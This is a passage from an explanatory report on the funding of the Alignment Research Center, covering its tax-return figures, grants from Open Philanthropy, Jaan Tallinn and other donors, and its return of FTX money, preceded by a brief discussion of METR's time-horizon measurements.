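A more serious criticism is that a computer could mark most of the original tasks, and developers find it easiest to train models on such tasks. A model might therefore have a long time horizon and still be poor at deciding which research idea to pursue, where success is hard to define and may take months to show. In that case, anyone who used the plot to predict when AI could take over research would expect it too soon.

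METR responded in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The results support the critics, at least for now, because progress on tasks that a computer can mark has not fully carried over to work that needs judgment. However, scores on the new tasks are harder for others to reproduce because they depend on the opinion of METR's staff. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

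## Who else paid for ARC, and which grants came later?

Open Philanthropy's $265,000 grant was more than ARC had spent in all of 2021. But ARC grew so quickly that the grant made up only about 6 percent of its 2022 revenue, and at least two other donors committed far more that year.

### ARC's accounts

ARC reports its income and spending each year on Form 990, the return that US nonprofits file with the IRS. The figures below come from three databases that reproduce parts of these returns: Grantable (2021 and 2024), Intellispect (2022), and Cause IQ (2023).

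| Year | Revenue | Spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | +$322,298 |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | +$3,040,852 |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | +$3,771,462 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | −$3,834,814 |

The 2021 figures cover only about nine months because Christiano founded ARC in April. The latest return in the databases is for 2024. The tax authority received ARC's 2022 and 2023 returns each in the middle of the following November, so a 2025 return may have arrived only recently.

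In 2022 Christiano worked about 60 hours a week and took no salary, while Mark Xu earned $365,792. Wages came to about $671,000, a little under half of the year's spending. ARC also gave away $262,000, mostly to individuals, and the ELK prizes presumably account for nearly all of that.

Most of ARC's later growth came from its new evaluations project. ARC had eight employees in 2022 and hired six people for the project that year. By 2023 it had 28 employees and its spending had more than quadrupled, but the theory side hired only two people that year.

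ARC ran a deficit in 2024 because of its transfer to METR, which made up about half of that year's spending. Without the transfer, ARC would have spent about $4.5 million and finished the year with a surplus of around $719,000.

### How much the March grant weighed

The grant was about 1.7 times ARC's spending in 2021, but 5.9 percent of its revenue in 2022. It would have covered about ten weeks of ARC's spending at its 2022 rate.

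ARC's reserves are probably a better measure of how much the grant mattered in March 2022. ARC had about $322,000 left over from 2021, and it awarded $274,000 in ELK prizes early in 2022. Paying the prizes from that reserve would have left less than $50,000, not enough to pay Xu for two months. The $265,000 grant could therefore have made a considerable difference when it came. But ARC hasn't published when its other donations arrived, and it may already have had plenty of money by then.

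These shares are approximate because a donor and a recipient can record the same grant in different years. ARC appears to use accrual accounting, under which a nonprofit normally counts an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the cash comes later. According to the form reproduced by GuideStar, Good Ventures must report its charitable payments on a cash basis, so it records a grant when it pays it. Good Ventures' tax year also seems to run from July to June, while ARC's is the calendar year.

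This makes little difference for the March grant, which almost certainly belongs in ARC's 2022 revenue. It matters more for those made near the end of the year, including Open Philanthropy's second grant.

### Other donors in 2022

The largest known grant to ARC that year came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 from him for ARC's general support, about eight times Open Philanthropy's March grant.

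Six recommenders assessed the applicants in that round. Each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do for an applicant at different levels of funding. For example, the first $500,000 might be very valuable and the next $500,000 much less so, because the organisation would already have paid for its most urgent work. Tallinn estimated the value of deferring to each recommender. Software used these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money. The recommenders revised their figures as they talked, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

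ARC's grant was more than twice the size of the next largest in the round and about 23 percent of the roughly $9.5 million on the list. Its size doesn't show that all six recommenders rated ARC highly, because the fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes moderately.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some listed grants might never happen, but ARC's accounts suggest that Tallinn's did. ARC reported $4,466,000 in contributions for 2022. Subtracting Tallinn's grant, Open Philanthropy's March grant and a $72,000 grant for a retreat leaves exactly $1,950,000. A round remainder is more likely if the total included Tallinn's oddly sized grant, though it could be a coincidence. If the grant was included, Tallinn supplied almost half of ARC's revenue that year.

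The $72,000 came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It paid for a week-long retreat where winners of the ELK contest could share their work and meet professional alignment researchers. The fund's grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the amount as $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another.

ARC's 2022 balance sheet probably explains the discrepancy. At the end of the year, ARC held $17,457 that donors had restricted to particular uses, which is exactly the difference between the two figures. Most likely, the fund paid $72,000 and ARC used only $54,543 of it, the cost of the retreat.

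Some of this money came indirectly from Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022. A proportional share of the retreat grant would be about $25,000. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and evaluated the grant, also worked at Open Philanthropy, though she wrote that her views in the report were her own. She thought the case for the retreat was "pretty straightforward", because the winners were unusually likely to contribute to alignment and such events had a good record of getting people into the field.

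The sum was small, but it shows that ARC's donors were less independent of one another than their names suggest. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the fund was trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy.

### The FTX money

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 of that year, leaving customers unable to withdraw their money. ARC responded with a short statement, *Funding from FTX* (2022), saying it intended to return the full amount.

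ARC believed that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, so it didn't wait for a court to decide whether it had to give the money back. It expected that the right way to do this might stay unclear for some time, depending on the bankruptcy proceedings, so it set the money aside and promised not to spend it. It remained open to reconsidering if the facts changed, for instance if the customers unexpectedly got everything back.

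ARC considered its own decision particularly easy because it hadn't spent most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had poorer prospects of raising more and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they wouldn't have started without FTX. That seems right, because an organisation that still has the money can return it by giving up future plans, but one that has spent it must find the money elsewhere, perhaps from donors who gave for something else.

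ARC's accounts are consistent with its statement. At the end of 2022, ARC recorded $1,250,000 under "other liabilities", evidently the FTX money, so it was treating the grant as a debt. The money doesn't seem to be in its revenue either, since ARC's net assets were $3,363,150, exactly its combined surplus from 2021 and 2022. If ARC had counted the FTX grant as income, its 2022 revenue would have been about $5.7 million, and Open Philanthropy's March grant would have been 4.6 percent of it.

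In an update dated 2024, ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. It didn't say how large those expenses were. ARC probably paid the estate during 2023, before it posted the update. Its total assets at the end of that year were $7,411,763, only about $277,000 more than its accumulated surpluses, and that difference is too small to include a debt of $1.25 million.

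### Open Philanthropy's second grant

Open Philanthropy recommended its second grant to ARC in November 2022, again for general support, of $1,250,000 over two years. In its public record of the grant, Good Ventures describes ARC as working on alignment techniques for present and future systems, without mentioning the evaluations team.

Granted lists a $1.3 million payment from the Good Ventures Foundation under 2023, which is evidently the same grant, rounded up. The whole sum appears under one year, so the two years were probably the period the grant was meant to cover rather than a payment schedule. ARC had no unpaid pledges on its books at the end of 2022, which also makes it likely that this grant belongs in its 2023 revenue.

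The amount is exactly what ARC had received from FTX, and Open Philanthropy recommended it in the month FTX collapsed. These facts and ARC's remark about other supporters suggest that Open Philanthropy may have replaced the FTX money, but neither organisation has said so publicly. ARC didn't name the supporters, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention FTX when it described the grant.

There are other ways to read the evidence. The larger second grant may simply reflect ARC's rapid growth and the funder's familiarity with it. ARC also wrote of "supporters" in the plural, and Tallinn's grant alone was large enough to cover the loss.

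Open Philanthropy would also have had less than three weeks to arrange a grant that replaced the FTX money and was settled in November. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes six weeks from first conversation to confirmation as an example of significant speed. That grant went to another alignment research group and was 128 times as large, so Open Philanthropy could well have moved faster for ARC.

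The grant's effect depends on whether it replaced FTX's money. If it did, it mostly let ARC carry on with plans it had already made. If Open Philanthropy would have made the grant anyway, the FTX collapse cost ARC $1.25 million that it could have spent in addition to this grant.

Karnofsky sat on ARC's board, and ARC's 2022 tax return lists him as secretary and treasurer, unpaid and working about an hour a week. The return covers the whole year and doesn't give the dates of his appointment. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to ARC that year, totaling $1,515,000.

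### Where the 2023 money came from

ARC's revenue more than doubled in 2023, to about $10 million. At least a third of that was for the evaluations team. In the first half of the year, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute were funders in another round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The largest grant in the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) was $3,247,000 for ARC's evaluations team.

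The Future of Life Institute published its own $1,401,000 recommendation for the team in July 2023, and Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which donors can make grants. The two amounts add up to exactly $3,247,000, so they are almost certainly the two halves of the same award, with Tallinn's share passing through Founders Pledge. Adding them to that award would count the money twice.

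Cause IQ also lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, which housed several effective altruism projects, including part of the Long-Term Future Fund's parent. The listing has no year and describes the grant only as general support, so the original donor could be any of several projects or people. The table is based on the assumption that all the money with a known source arrived in 2023.

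| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, probably for Tallinn | $1,846,000 | Evaluations team |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,500,000 | General support |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,401,000 | Evaluations team |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $1,250,000 | General support |
| Recommended by Longview Philanthropy | $220,000 | Evaluations team |
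| No donor identified | about $3,827,000 | Unknown |

On this count, about 38 percent of ARC's 2023 revenue has no named donor. The true share could be higher. If the Effective Ventures money arrived in 2022, the amount without a named donor rises to about $5.3 million. Longview's $220,000 may also have come through Effective Ventures, in which case the table counts it twice. The share would be lower if part of Tallinn's 2022 grant reached ARC in 2023. Cause IQ counts four more grants to ARC without naming the donors on its free page, so some of the missing names are probably in other funders' tax returns.

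Similarly, if Open Philanthropy's second grant belongs to 2023, nobody has publicly accounted for about $1.95 million of ARC's 2022 revenue.

### Grants since 2023

Tallinn's later support for ARC was much smaller. ARC isn't in the list of awards that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published for the second half of 2023. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $197,000 in general support for ARC, including $50,000 that ARC had already received as an advance.

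The six recommenders on the round's main track allocated $142,000 of the $197,000. Three on a freedom track added $16,000, and three on a fairness track allocated nothing. The rest came from a calculated average of all the recommenders' views. METR, by then a separate applicant, got almost the same amount, $204,000.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers the next round, lists $548,000 for METR and nothing for ARC. Of METR's amount, $428,000 depended on it raising matching donations. ARC may not have applied, since the fund doesn't publish a list of applicants.

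ARC must have had other large donors in 2024. Even if all of Tallinn's $197,000 arrived that year, it would account for less than 4 percent of the $5.2 million in revenue. The other $5 million or so has no publicly identified source. Some of it may have been for the evaluations team, whose staff were still moving to METR that year.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have made a third grant to ARC. In 2025 its public list of grants to ARC still included only the two from 2022. Together they equal about 7.5 percent of the revenue ARC reported from 2021 to 2024, and the March grant alone equals 1.3 percent. The money that can be traced to Open Philanthropy was far below the high share of a grantee's funding that it had been wary of providing in 2017.

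There is also no public record of a 2026 grant to ARC from Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called. But the funder still supports alignment theory. Its $160 million for Resolution, which works on both theory and experiments, is about 600 times ARC's first grant. Of that, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the money to alignment researchers elsewhere, but it hasn't named ARC as a recipient.
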